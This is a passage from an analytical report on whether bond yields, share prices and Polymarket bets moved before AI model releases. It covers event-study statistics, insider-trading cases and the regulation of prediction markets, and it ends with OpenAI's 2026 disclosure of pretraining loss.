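| 30 trading days either side | 10 points | 8.6 points | 1.2 |

The one-day window gives the best chance of detecting an effect, but a researcher who used it would report only a fifth of its true size, which statisticians call attenuation. The widest window captures no more of the effect than the middle one and has 40 percent more noise. Widening the window would have helped only if it captured at least 40 percent more of the effect.

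For Federal Reserve announcements, Casini and McCloskey suggest a partial solution when the leak is small. The researcher can measure the surprise over half an hour, using interest-rate futures, and the price reaction over an hour or a day. There is no equally precise measure of the surprise in an AI release. The nearest substitute in these studies is a Metaculus forecast.

### Thirty releases and government bonds

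Andrews and Farboodi chose US government bonds because they have no direct connection to AI companies. Share prices move with expected profits, but a government bond pays the same amount however AI develops. If investors expect AI to make people much richer, they have less reason to save for the future, so yields should rise. Yields should also rise if investors fear that AI will kill everyone, because their savings would then be useless.

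The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four laboratories most consistently near the top of the LMArena ranking. Bond yields fell around these releases, by more than 10 basis points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release.

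Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. February 20, 2025, for example, falls within fifteen trading days of five releases, from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on January 30 to GPT-4.5 on February 27. Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that estimates a separate effect for each day before and after a release and adds together the effects of nearby releases. This works properly only if every release has the same effect. The effects surely differ to some extent, so the estimate for the days before one release may include the after-effects of another.

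To see whether chance could explain the fall, they drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the calculation on each set. The p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Because they tested many bonds, they corrected the p-values for the number of tests. The corrected p-value was 0.039 for the window of 15 trading days either side of a release and 0.132 for the window of 30, so only the shorter window's result is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

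Another test shifts the whole series of yields forward or backward in time but keeps the real release dates, so it accounts for laboratories releasing models in response to one another. Its corrected values are 0.080 and 0.150. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it could use only the 22 release dates up to July 7, 2025.

These corrections account for the choice of bond but not the choice of window. Andrews and Farboodi note that doubling the smaller p-value gives a conservative p-value for both windows together, which is 0.078 for the random-date test. They prefer the 30-day window, partly because it can capture more leaked information, but its result is weaker. They add that the shorter window makes sense if most of the reaction comes in the last 15 days before a release. Choosing a window after seeing where prices moved would make the evidence look stronger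 than it is, although Björkegren took the 15-day window from an earlier version of their paper.

They expect leaks to make their estimates too small, because some news comes out before even the wide window opens. The argument is sound if the effect is real, but it can't make an insignificant result significant. Noise can also exaggerate an effect. In the hypothetical example, the average over 15-day windows has a typical error of 6 points, so only estimates of about 12 points or more would count as significant, and those would overstate the true effect of 10.

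Leaks don't always shrink the reaction to a particular release. If investors were disappointed by GPT-5, as many other people were, a window that opened after the months of hints would measure only the price correction, and the researcher would get the direction of the overall effect wrong.

Even if the fall in yields is real, it doesn't show which belief changed. In a simple model with one representative investor, the average release could have lowered either expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi think these figures may be surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is that AI could enrich people who already save much of their income, and their savings would push yields down while the economy grew faster.

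### Did bond investors and forecasters learn the same thing?

A release can disappoint, and averaging it with a success may hide the reactions to both. Andrews and Farboodi therefore sorted the releases using a Metaculus question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a single system must pass for human in a demanding version of the Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The expected date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13.

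The fall in yields was concentrated in the 17 releases that brought the date closer:

| Releases | Random dates, ±15 days | Random dates, ±30 days | Shifted yields, ±15 days | Shifted yields, ±30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Expected date moved closer (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Expected date moved away (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

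All p-values here are corrected. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, because the smaller group may have too few releases to show an effect. A better check is whether yields fell more across all 30 releases when the expected date moved closer by more. Over the 15 days either side of a release, they tended to. The rank correlation was 0.50 for ten-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds, with a p-value of 0.003 across all the bonds tested. Over 30 days either side, the correlations fell to 0.15 and 0.22, and the p-value rose to 0.441.

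The p-value of 0.003 probably overstates the evidence, because the rank test treats the 30 releases as independent observations. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini came out on consecutive days, so their windows share 30 of 31 trading days and will have nearly the same changes in yields and in the forecast. Counting both is close to counting one observation twice, and 2025 has several such clusters.

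The sorting also doesn't isolate what people learned from the release itself. If a public research result came out ten days before a launch and made forecasters expect AI sooner, the launch would go into the "closer" group. If the result also moved bond prices, the study would show forecasters and investors agreeing about news unrelated to the new model. This would still be evidence that bond investors care about AI, but not that they had heard about the model early.

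Yields did not rise around the 13 releases that pushed the date away, possibly because those releases weren't bad news in every respect. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability that human-level AI will exist before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 "bad" releases and 1.3 points around the 17 "good" ones. Almost all of these changes came in 2022 and 2023, because by the fall of 2023 the forecast was consistently above 95 percent and had little room to rise. A release can therefore push back the date when forecasters expect a demanding kind of general AI and still make them slightly more confident in human-level AI by 2040.

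### Open and closed models

In January 2026, Björkegren repeated the analysis with more open-weight models. His sample has 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. It includes models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek, and the open models from Google and OpenAI.

Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release, much as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about 10 around the median open one. When he pooled the two kinds, the effect was about zero. The regression estimates for 30-year bonds were somewhat larger, with a fall of 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and a rise of 11 to 15 for open ones. The difference between closed and open models has a p-value below 0.01. The rise for open models is less certain, because in several of his tests he could not clearly distinguish it from the general trend in yields.

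Pooling makes the estimated total effect of AI on bonds much more believable. Björkegren points out that the earlier results implied the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was around 4.25 percent. If open releases pushed yields back up, the total could be close to zero.

He also sorted the releases by Metaculus revision and found no meaningful difference, which seems to contradict Andrews and Farboodi. But if open and closed models move yields in opposite directions, mixing them could hide a pattern among closed models alone. When he split the releases by both model type and revision, yields did fall more around the closed models that brought the expected date closer. Those estimates are extremely imprecise, so they don't settle the disagreement. Andrews and Farboodi have since added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek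 to their sample. Yields still fell around the releases that brought the date closer, though with less statistical significance.

It isn't obvious why bond investors should care so much about a model's license. Björkegren suggests that many kinds of company can build on open models and might borrow to do so, which would raise interest rates. He also split the releases by test score, by distance from the best model of the day and, for open models, by country. Counting the license and the Metaculus revision, that makes five splits. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching a p-value of 0.01 would still be about 5 percent. The license was his main question, so this is only a mild reason to doubt the result.

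### The day before a release

Andrews and Farboodi found that around the same releases, Nvidia's shares and the S&P 500 mostly behaved as they would around random dates. But an index can stay flat while some companies gain and others lose, and Nvidia is only one company.

*AI Premium* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) compares companies by their exposure to growth in AI use. It measures that growth each week with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of AI models. A company counts as highly exposed if its shares tend to do well relative to the market in weeks when AI use grows quickly. The most exposed companies aren't always the obvious ones. The advertising-software company AppLovin ranks highest in the S&P 500, while the chipmaker AMD is among the lowest.

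They then calculated how much the most exposed fifth of companies gained relative to the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The adjusted figures remove the part of the return that six standard features of the stock market would predict.

| Window | Return | t-statistic | Adjusted return | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13% | 2.59 | 0.61% | 1.62 |
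| Release day and day after | 0.70% | 1.95 | 0.45% | 1.53 |
| Release day to five days after | 1.73% | 3.31 | 0.93% | 1.80 |

Adding the day before the release raises the return from 0.70 to 1.13 percent. It also raises the t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, from just below 2 to well above it. Values above about 2 usually count as significant. This doesn't establish that news leaked on the last day, because Borri and colleagues did not test the difference between the two windows, and that difference may not be significant even if only one of the returns is.

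The three-day and two-day returns differ by 0.42 percentage points, which is approximately the return on the day before. The reported figures allow a rough test of whether that return is significant. Dividing each window's return by its t-statistic gives standard errors of 0.435 for the three-day window and 0.361 for the two-day one. If the return on the day before is unrelated to the returns on the next two days, its squared standard error is the difference between the squares of those figures. Its standard error is then 0.24 and its t-statistic is 1.7, which is not significant. A modest correlation of 0.2 between the day before and the next two days would raise the t-statistic to 2.3, and one of −0.2 would lower it to 1.3.

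The adjusted returns differ by only 0.16 points, and the same calculation gives a t-statistic of 0.7. The exposed companies outperformed the others by an average of about 0.6 percent a week over the period, so any extra day should add about 0.12 points. The day before a release therefore doesn't stand out.

The five days before a release look more unusual. Borri and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups, measured from five days before the release, reached about 3.5 percent and leveled off about five days after it. Only 1.7 points of this came from release day onward, so about half of the gain seems to have come earlier. By a rough calculation, the earlier gain is somewhat more than two standard errors above what the exposed companies normally gained in five days. Adjusting for the standard market features roughly halves the gain from release day onward and might also halve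 the earlier gain. For 36 releases by less prominent developers, the total gap was only about 2 percent, with little movement beforehand.

### Why prices might move before a release

Leaks are a natural explanation for these early movements, and Casini and McCloskey review research on a precedent at the Federal Reserve. US shares have tended to rise in the 24 hours before the Fed's scheduled decisions, and some researchers trace this to leaks and informal contacts. Others found unusual trading in the direction of the coming surprise while reporters held the decision under embargo. The bond studies don't provide such direct evidence about AI because they don't measure what any trader knew.

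The timing of the yield movements partly fits leaks. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days (two to three weeks) before a release. Most of the outside testers listed earlier got access less than two weeks ahead, so they probably can't explain the start of the fall on their own, although employees and some reporters would have known sooner. Björkegren found that yields moved mainly in the last seven business days, which fits the testers better. The gap between open and closed models stopped growing after the release. If leaks caused the gap, bond investors had learned most of what they would learn by launch day.

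Yields could have diverged in this way even if bond traders knew little about a model. Meta, Alibaba and Mistral mostly released open models in these years, while Anthropic's flagship models were closed, so a trader who knew only which laboratory was about to launch a model could usually have guessed whether it would be open.

Yields can also move before a release by chance, even if no one knew about it in advance. If yields wander at random and happen to end a window lower than they began, on average about half of the fall will come before the release, which is in the middle of the window. The shape of the movement is slightly better evidence of advance knowledge. A random fall should on average look like a straight line across the window, whereas yields in the longer windows of both bond studies stayed roughly flat until about 15 days before the release. But Andrews and Farboodi's corrected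 p-values are for the change over the whole window, not for the part before the release.

Unrelated news can also come just before a release. GPT-4 and the first version of Claude came out on March 14, 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A bank failure sends investors into government bonds, and the resulting drop in yields would look just like a leak about GPT-4. Andrews and Farboodi checked for this by leaving out dates. Omitting any one date left the results similar, but omitting some combinations of two or three made the results statistically insignificant, though still in the same direction.

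Laboratories also choose their release dates. If they tend to launch when yields are falling anyway, prices will seem to anticipate the launch. Andrews and Farboodi compared the releases with dates drawn from Fed meetings, large technology conferences, economic reports and bond auctions. The releases that brought the expected AI date closer still stood out for long-term bonds, even after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. These checks make a simple coincidence of timing unlikely, but they can't rule out a laboratory reacting to something the controls don't measure, such as a competitor's progress, which could both hurry a launch and move the market.

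Leaks explain why prices might move early, but not why yields fell on average. If investors' expectations were unbiased, good and bad surprises should roughly balance, so an average fall over 30 releases needs another explanation. AI may have kept beating investors' expectations for three years, as the rising forecast for human-level AI suggests it did for some forecasters. Given Björkegren's result, it is also possible that the 30 dates left out most of the releases that pushed yields up.

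Leaks probably contributed to the early movement in share prices, which appeared almost only around releases from the most closely watched developers. The case is weaker for bonds because the overall effect on their prices is uncertain. A better test would record the date of the first leak about each model. If leaks are the cause, prices should start to move soon after that date, and they should not move before launch for models that stayed secret. The result would still be imprecise, because there are only about 30 releases and few were kept fully secret.

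## Insiders' bets on launch dates in prediction markets

Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, along with the address of the wallet, or account, used. Anyone can see when a wallet first appeared, its bets and its winnings. This reveals more about who traded ahead of a launch than bond or share prices, which don't identify traders. However, the wallets carry no names, and one person can open several. The record is therefore good evidence of suspicious timing but much weaker evidence of what a trader knew.

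### The bets and what they prove

In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched a web browser built around ChatGPT in October 2025, 13 wallets that had never traded bet a combined $309,486 on the right outcome. The figure comes from the financial data company Unusual Whales, via a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

New wallets are common on Polymarket. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) counted 3.17 million accounts over almost four years, or about 3,800 new ones every 40 hours on average. Thirteen new wallets are therefore not unusual, but these staked an average of $24,000 each, and few people bet that much as soon as they open an account. To judge the cluster, a researcher would also need to know how many new wallets bet as heavily on the wrong date.

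The sums were smaller for GPT-5.2. In early December 2025, a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, The Information reported. The four accounts could belong to an employee with several wallets or to four people who guessed well.

The suspicion that insiders bet on GPT-5's launch date comes partly from an early price rise in the launch-week market, which began on August 3, 2025. Björkegren uses this rise as an example of how to gauge leakage. But public leaks and hints could also explain it, so it doesn't show that anyone traded on secret information.

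In the largest case, prosecutors say that Michele Spagnuolo, a security engineer at Google, traded as "AlphaRaccoon" and made $1.2 million betting on Google's Year in Search rankings for 2025. According to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026), he bet that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person when Polymarket's price implied a probability near zero. Prosecutors allege in the complaint, which Fortune (2026) describes, that he had first backed Kendrick Lamar and placed new bets when Google's internal data changed.

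AlphaRaccoon reportedly also profited from bets on the launch window of Google's Gemini 3.0 model, and Nechepurenko lists trading before that launch among suspected insider cases. The charges ABC News describes cover only the search rankings. A conviction would make the Gemini suspicion more believable but would not prove it.

OpenAI has confirmed one case of insider betting. In February 2026, WIRED reported that the company had fired an employee. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, had told staff that the person "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets." OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or trades, so outsiders can't connect that person to the browser wallets or any others.

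| Episode | What is established | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The price began rising four days early | Someone knew the date |
| OpenAI's browser, October 2025 | 13 new wallets bet $309,486 within 40 hours of launch | Their owners knew the date |
| Gemini 3.0, late 2025 | Researchers list trading before launch as suspicious | A Google insider placed the bets |
| Google's search rankings, December 2025 | AlphaRaccoon won $1.2 million, and prosecutors charged an engineer | He used confidential data, which a court has yet to decide |
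| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Four accounts made over $13,000 | Their owners had inside information |
| OpenAI dismissal, reported February 2026 | OpenAI says an employee misused confidential information | Which bets the employee made |

Unusual Whales also searched OpenAI-themed markets back to March 2023 and flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades. Its criteria included account age, trading history and bet size. One wallet appeared two days after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Its owner bet that Altman would return, made over $16,000 and never used the wallet to bet again.

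Those features also fit an enthusiast who opens an account to bet on the one company he follows. If 2 percent of large bettors on OpenAI were insiders, and 80 percent of insiders and 10 percent of everyone else triggered the flags, only 14 percent of the flagged positions, about 11 of the 77, would belong to insiders. The true rates are unknown, and a flag could be much better evidence than this, but the count of 77 suspected insider trades doesn't show how many came from insiders.

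### A screen of 93,000 markets

Mitts and Ofir, in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, looked for the same pattern across Polymarket, using over 93,000 markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market, because an insider may know about one event and nothing about others. The score combines five signals:

- how large the bet was compared with other traders' bets
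- how large it was compared with the same trader's other bets
- how profitable it was
- how soon before the event the trader placed it
- how consistently the trader bet on one side

The screen flagged 210,718 pairs. The flagged traders won 69.9 percent of the time. In a permutation test, Mitts and Ofir compared this rate with results from shuffled versions of the data and found it was more than 60 standard deviations above chance. They estimate the anomalous profit at $143 million.

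A win rate of 70 percent isn't remarkable in itself, since anyone who buys contracts at 70 cents should win about that often. Profitability is also one of the five signals, so the screen partly selects for winning trades, which raises the win rate. The comparison with chance is fair only if the shuffled data go through the same selection. The profit averages about $680 per pair, which suggests that the typical flagged trade was very different from the browser bets.

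Mitts and Ofir call the $143 million "almost certainly a lower bound," because the screen covers only purchases, leaves out positions below $500 and misses insiders who keep their bets small. These omissions lower the estimate, but profits from any lucky or skillful traders whom the screen flagged by mistake raise it. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that some patterns may be coincidence, and that a bet that looks suspicious alone may have been a hedge against another position. The figure is a useful estimate of unusual profits, but calling it a minimum for insider profits is too confident.

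Another method, by Gomez-Cram and colleagues, flags 1,950 accounts as likely insiders because they were new, bet on a single event and then stopped betting. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, points out that nobody has measured how often these flags are right. In one encouraging case, a flagged account's profit matches to the dollar the profit in the indictment of Gannon Van Dyke, a US soldier charged with betting on the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

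### The Information Leakage Score

Nechepurenko's Information Leakage Score measures a market instead of a trader:

ILS = (price when the news breaks − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

The final value is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 means the price had not moved toward the final value before the news, and a score of 1 means it had already reached it. This is the same calculation as the share of a probability gap that a leak closes, applied to market prices.

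One of Nechepurenko's examples is a contract on whether newly released files about Jeffrey Epstein would name Ehud Barak, a former prime minister of Israel. It opened at 0.170, had reached 0.629 by the assumed time of the news, and paid out at 1. The score is (0.629 − 0.170) / (1 − 0.170), or 0.553, so more than half of the rise seemed to come before the news.

The assumed time was wrong by almost four days. A photograph of Barak had come out on December 18, 2025, and traders argued for days about whether it counted under the contract's rules. Correcting the time barely changed the score, which came to 0.570, but eight of the fifteen wallets that had seemed early had in fact bought after the news. Of the purchases that really were early, 93 percent came from one professional trader active in more than 5,000 markets. Nechepurenko concluded that the score was not evidence of insider trading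 in this case.

Using the wrong time for the news also explains much of the trouble in the pilot study. Nechepurenko compared 725 markets on political, regulatory and corporate events with 683 controls, mostly sports and counting contests, where he expected fewer insiders. He had no record of when each piece of news broke, so he assumed it broke 24 hours before the market formally settled. The controls showed positive scores more often than the other markets.

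A football match ends just before its market settles, so the price a day earlier predates the news. A regulator's decision, however, may be public for days before the exchange settles the contract. By the assumed time of the news, the price had already reacted or was fluctuating afterward, so any earlier leak went undetected. When Nechepurenko moved the assumed time to two hours before settlement, the positive scores among the suspect markets disappeared, which is the opposite of what real leaks should produce.

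The score can also be high when traders were nearly certain from the start. For example, a contract that opens at 94 cents and drifts up to 99.6 scores 0.93. Nechepurenko therefore excludes markets that open below 10 cents or above 90.

Contracts of the form "by date Y" cause a different problem, and most documented insider cases involve them. Their price should fall each day without a launch, because less time remains. Suppose a contract on a launch within 30 days opens at 60 cents, and the chance of a launch is the same each day until it happens. After 20 days without a launch, the price should be down to 26 cents. If the launch is then a complete surprise, the raw score is (0.26 − 0.60) / 0.40, or about −0.84, as if traders had bet against the launch.

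Now suppose insiders have been buying and the price is still 60 cents on day 20. The raw score is zero, which suggests no leak, even though their purchases have held the price 34 cents above the expected 26 cents. Measured from that expected price, the early movement is 0.84 of the original gap. This correction depends heavily on the assumed pattern of launches, though. A constant daily chance is a crude baseline because laboratories choose their dates, avoid weekends and react to competitors.

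For now, the score is more useful for defining leakage than for detecting it, because the method rarely works in practice. A later test, *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026), produced a usable score for deadline contracts in only 88 of 12,708 candidate markets, and only 12 of those stayed stable when the assumed event time shifted slightly. Of 32 markets from documented insider episodes, only one could be scored, with a score of 0.012.

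### How little a date says about quality

An insider who bets on a launch date may know nothing about the model's abilities. For example, a web designer preparing the announcement page could know the date without having seen any test scores. Google said its engineer had found the search rankings in marketing material, using a tool available to every employee.

Fan and colleagues separated two predictions that a deadline bet can contain, whether the event will happen and when. Their method also works for model launches. Suppose a contract on a launch by December 13 costs 30 cents, and one on a launch by December 31 costs 75. These prices imply a 40 percent chance that a model launched by December 31 will be out by the 13th. A trader who buys the first contract and wins makes 70 cents. Ten of those cents (0.40 × 0.25) come from being right that the model would launch by December 31, and the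 other 60 come from being right that it would launch by the 13th. None come from predicting the model's quality, since the contract pays the same however good the model is.

The launch date may still be a slight clue to a model's strength, since a laboratory might hurry a strong model or hold back a weak one. A reader who thinks a sudden rise in the odds of an early launch is 1.2 times as likely for a strong model as for a weak one should raise her probability that the model is strong from 0.30 to 0.34. GPT-5 is a reason not to expect more, since traders largely foresaw its date but not its disappointing rank on LMArena.

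Fan and colleagues studied 338 groups of Polymarket contracts on geopolitical conflicts and concluded that profits from good timing also don't, by themselves, show that traders had inside knowledge of the dates. Only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen. A few large accounts earned most of the profits from timing, but their trades didn't help predict whether an event would happen within days once the current price was taken into account, perhaps because the price already reflected them. The data include no AI launches, where one company chooses the date and many employees may know it.

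### Do insiders make prices more accurate?

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* quotes Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, defending informed bets by praising the "financial incentive to divulge information to the market." An engineer who can't talk to a reporter can still move a price by betting, and everyone who looks at the price learns something.

Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) explains how much an insider's trades reveal through the price. In his model, one insider trades alongside "noise traders," who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the facts. A market maker sets the price but sees only the total of their orders. Because a large buy order might come from the insider, the market maker raises the price with each additional share bought.

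Suppose a contract costs 30 cents, an insider knows it will pay $1, and the price rises by a cent for every 1,000 shares he buys. In a single round of trading, everyone pays the final price. If he buys 10,000 shares, he pays 40 cents each and makes $6,000. If he buys 50,000, he pays 80 cents each and makes $10,000. His best choice is 35,000 shares at 65 cents, for a profit of $12,250. He stops halfway between the old price and the $1 payout because buying more would raise the cost of his other shares by more than he would make on the additional ones.

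A reader who takes the price as her probability would then have 0.62 bits of surprise at launch instead of 1.74. If the insider can trade many times, he spreads out his purchases to hide them among the noise traders' orders. In the continuous-time version of Kyle's model, the price reflects everything he knows by the end of trading. This supports Coplan's argument, at least while enough other people keep trading.

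*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz, gives a reason to let informed traders profit. Some mispricing has to remain to reward people for gathering information. If prices already contained all information, nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it, so nobody would gather it, and prices would stop being informative.

The argument applies better to an outsider who spends her evenings searching a company's website for traces of a new model than to an employee who learned the date at work without looking for it. His profit may even discourage the outsider, since she can expect to earn less from her research if someone with the launch calendar trades first. The market could then have a more accurate price in the last two days but lose the legitimate information that outsiders would have provided earlier.

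The other traders have a stronger reason to leave. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a "no-trade theorem" in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982), which is closely related to Aumann's result about disagreement. If rational people share a prior, have no reason to trade except private information, and all know that everyone is willing to accept a certain deal, then none of them can expect to gain from it. A bet only moves money from one person to another, so if a stranger is eager to buy at 30 cents, the seller should ask what the stranger knows. Once she takes the offer itself into account, she no longer wants to sell.

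People do bet on AI launches, so some of the theorem's conditions fail. They bet because they enjoy it, start from different priors, or overrate their own judgment, and the insider profits from their losses. In Kyle's model, the insider's profit shrinks as noise trading falls. When nobody is left to trade against, he has no reason to bet, and his information doesn't reach the price.

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom (1985) showed how insiders hurt even traders who never deal with them. Suppose a market maker trades shares that pay $1 if a launch happens by the deadline, and thinks the chance of that is 30 percent. If one trader in ten knows the answer and the rest buy or sell at random, he must sell at 34 cents and buy at 26 to break even. If three in ten know, he must sell at 44 and buy at 19. A trader without inside knowledge who buys a share and then sells it back to him loses 25 cents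 instead of 8.

It is unclear how many traders leave because of insiders. Polymarket's volume grew more than a thousandfold between 2020 and 2026, even as these scandals accumulated, so insiders have not driven traders away from the exchange as a whole. A small market on one company's launch date is more vulnerable, because a large share of the people who care about it may work at that company.

Another objection is that insider bets breach a duty of confidence, even if they make the market price more accurate. Mitts and Ofir describe profits on product launches as misappropriated trade secrets. The employee has promised to keep the date private, but he makes a few thousand dollars by betting on it on an exchange that competitors can watch. The bet may also give him a financial stake in when the launch happens. For launch dates, this objection seems stronger than the case for accuracy, since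 the public gains little from learning about GPT-5.2 two days early. The balance might be different for a secret about a dangerous model, but a bet on a launch date doesn't reveal that kind of secret.

### US law and platform rules in 2026

American insider-trading law developed around securities such as shares, and most event contracts probably aren't securities. The main regulator of event contracts is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures and similar contracts. Its anti-fraud rule, Rule 180.1, resembles the one for securities, but traders may use information they obtained lawfully if they deceive nobody. The usual legal theory against an employee is misappropriation, meaning that he broke a duty by trading on confidential information he took from his employer.

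Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud. Mitts and Ofir note that this charge requires the information to have had commercial value to its owner, which is doubtful for a military plan or a celebrity's engagement. A laboratory's launch date should meet that requirement more easily.

Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* that contracts on a CFTC-regulated exchange fall under the Commodity Exchange Act. Kalshi, Polymarket's main competitor, is such an exchange. Early in 2026, Mitts and Ofir described the legal status of Polymarket as a gray area, which gave insiders a reason to prefer it.

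Enforcement began that year. In February, the CFTC confirmed in an advisory that it could apply its anti-fraud rule to prediction markets. Kalshi banned two people it accused of insider trading, one of them a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. In April, prosecutors charged Van Dyke with using classified information to make about $410,000. It was the first US indictment for insider trading on a prediction market, and he pleaded not guilty.

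On May 27, prosecutors charged Spagnuolo with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the CFTC filed a civil complaint. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes this as the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) reported another corporate case the same month.

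If courts uphold the misappropriation theory in the Google case, it would also cover an OpenAI employee who bets on a launch date. H.R. 7004, a bill by Representative Ritchie Torres, would not cover such a bet because it applies only to federal officials and congressional staff.

Companies and exchanges have tightened their own rules. OpenAI bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain on prediction markets, and The Information reported that more companies were extending their share-trading policies to cover such bets. By June, Kalshi had announced that traders in some sensitive markets must disclose where they work, and that it would set up a whistleblower channel, according to Sun Media's *Google工程師靠內部數據狂賺120萬美元 預測市場爆發內線交易危機* (2026).

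The CFTC approved a rule on November 23 that changes how exchanges report data on event contracts. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that exchanges must also collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027. That could let investigators compare a cluster of new accounts with a company's staff list, which they can't do with a public blockchain alone.

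On December 4, the commission approved a second rule, which replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the rule covers contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts and takes effect 60 days after publication. A model's launch date fits none of these categories, so the test probably won't apply to contracts on launch dates.

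## Facts that laboratories held back: training progress and cryptography in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed facts they could have kept secret for much longer than a launch date, which an employee who bets on it reveals only days early. OpenAI published a record of how fast its base models had been improving, and two weeks later both companies revealed that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

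### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining but hasn't yet learned to follow instructions or reason at length. During pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Laboratories rarely publish the loss of their base models. OpenAI did so on November 22, 2026, for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

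Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a model's loss, also called log-perplexity. The value for each token in a test text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token when predicting it. The loss is the average of these values. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9, the values are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.73. The loss is the model's average surprisal, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) instead of bits.

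OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, three years of earlier progress would take about five months. Cotra and colleagues left out a still better internal model that OpenAI had not released.

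The figure of seven is rough. With only 13 models in the record, the speed-up can be anywhere from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text, introduced with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer method tends to use longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Without a correction, the chart would understate progress before 2026 and overstate the speed-up, but the change came too early to explain the drop in 2026 itself.

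The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artifact of the measurement, partly because newer models train more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference. That is reassuring, but he couldn't test OpenAI's models, and nobody outside the company can repeat measurements made on its private code.

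### What outsiders could have worked out

OpenAI's researchers could measure each model's loss as soon as pretraining ended, so they knew most of these numbers months before the public did. But a change in slope shows up only after several models, so even an insider who saw every result in February 2026 couldn't have known that METR would later date a break to that month.

Outsiders had to rely on launched models, whose abilities also depend on everything a company does after pretraining. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capabilities, which gives these scores for four OpenAI models:

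| Model | Launch | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 |

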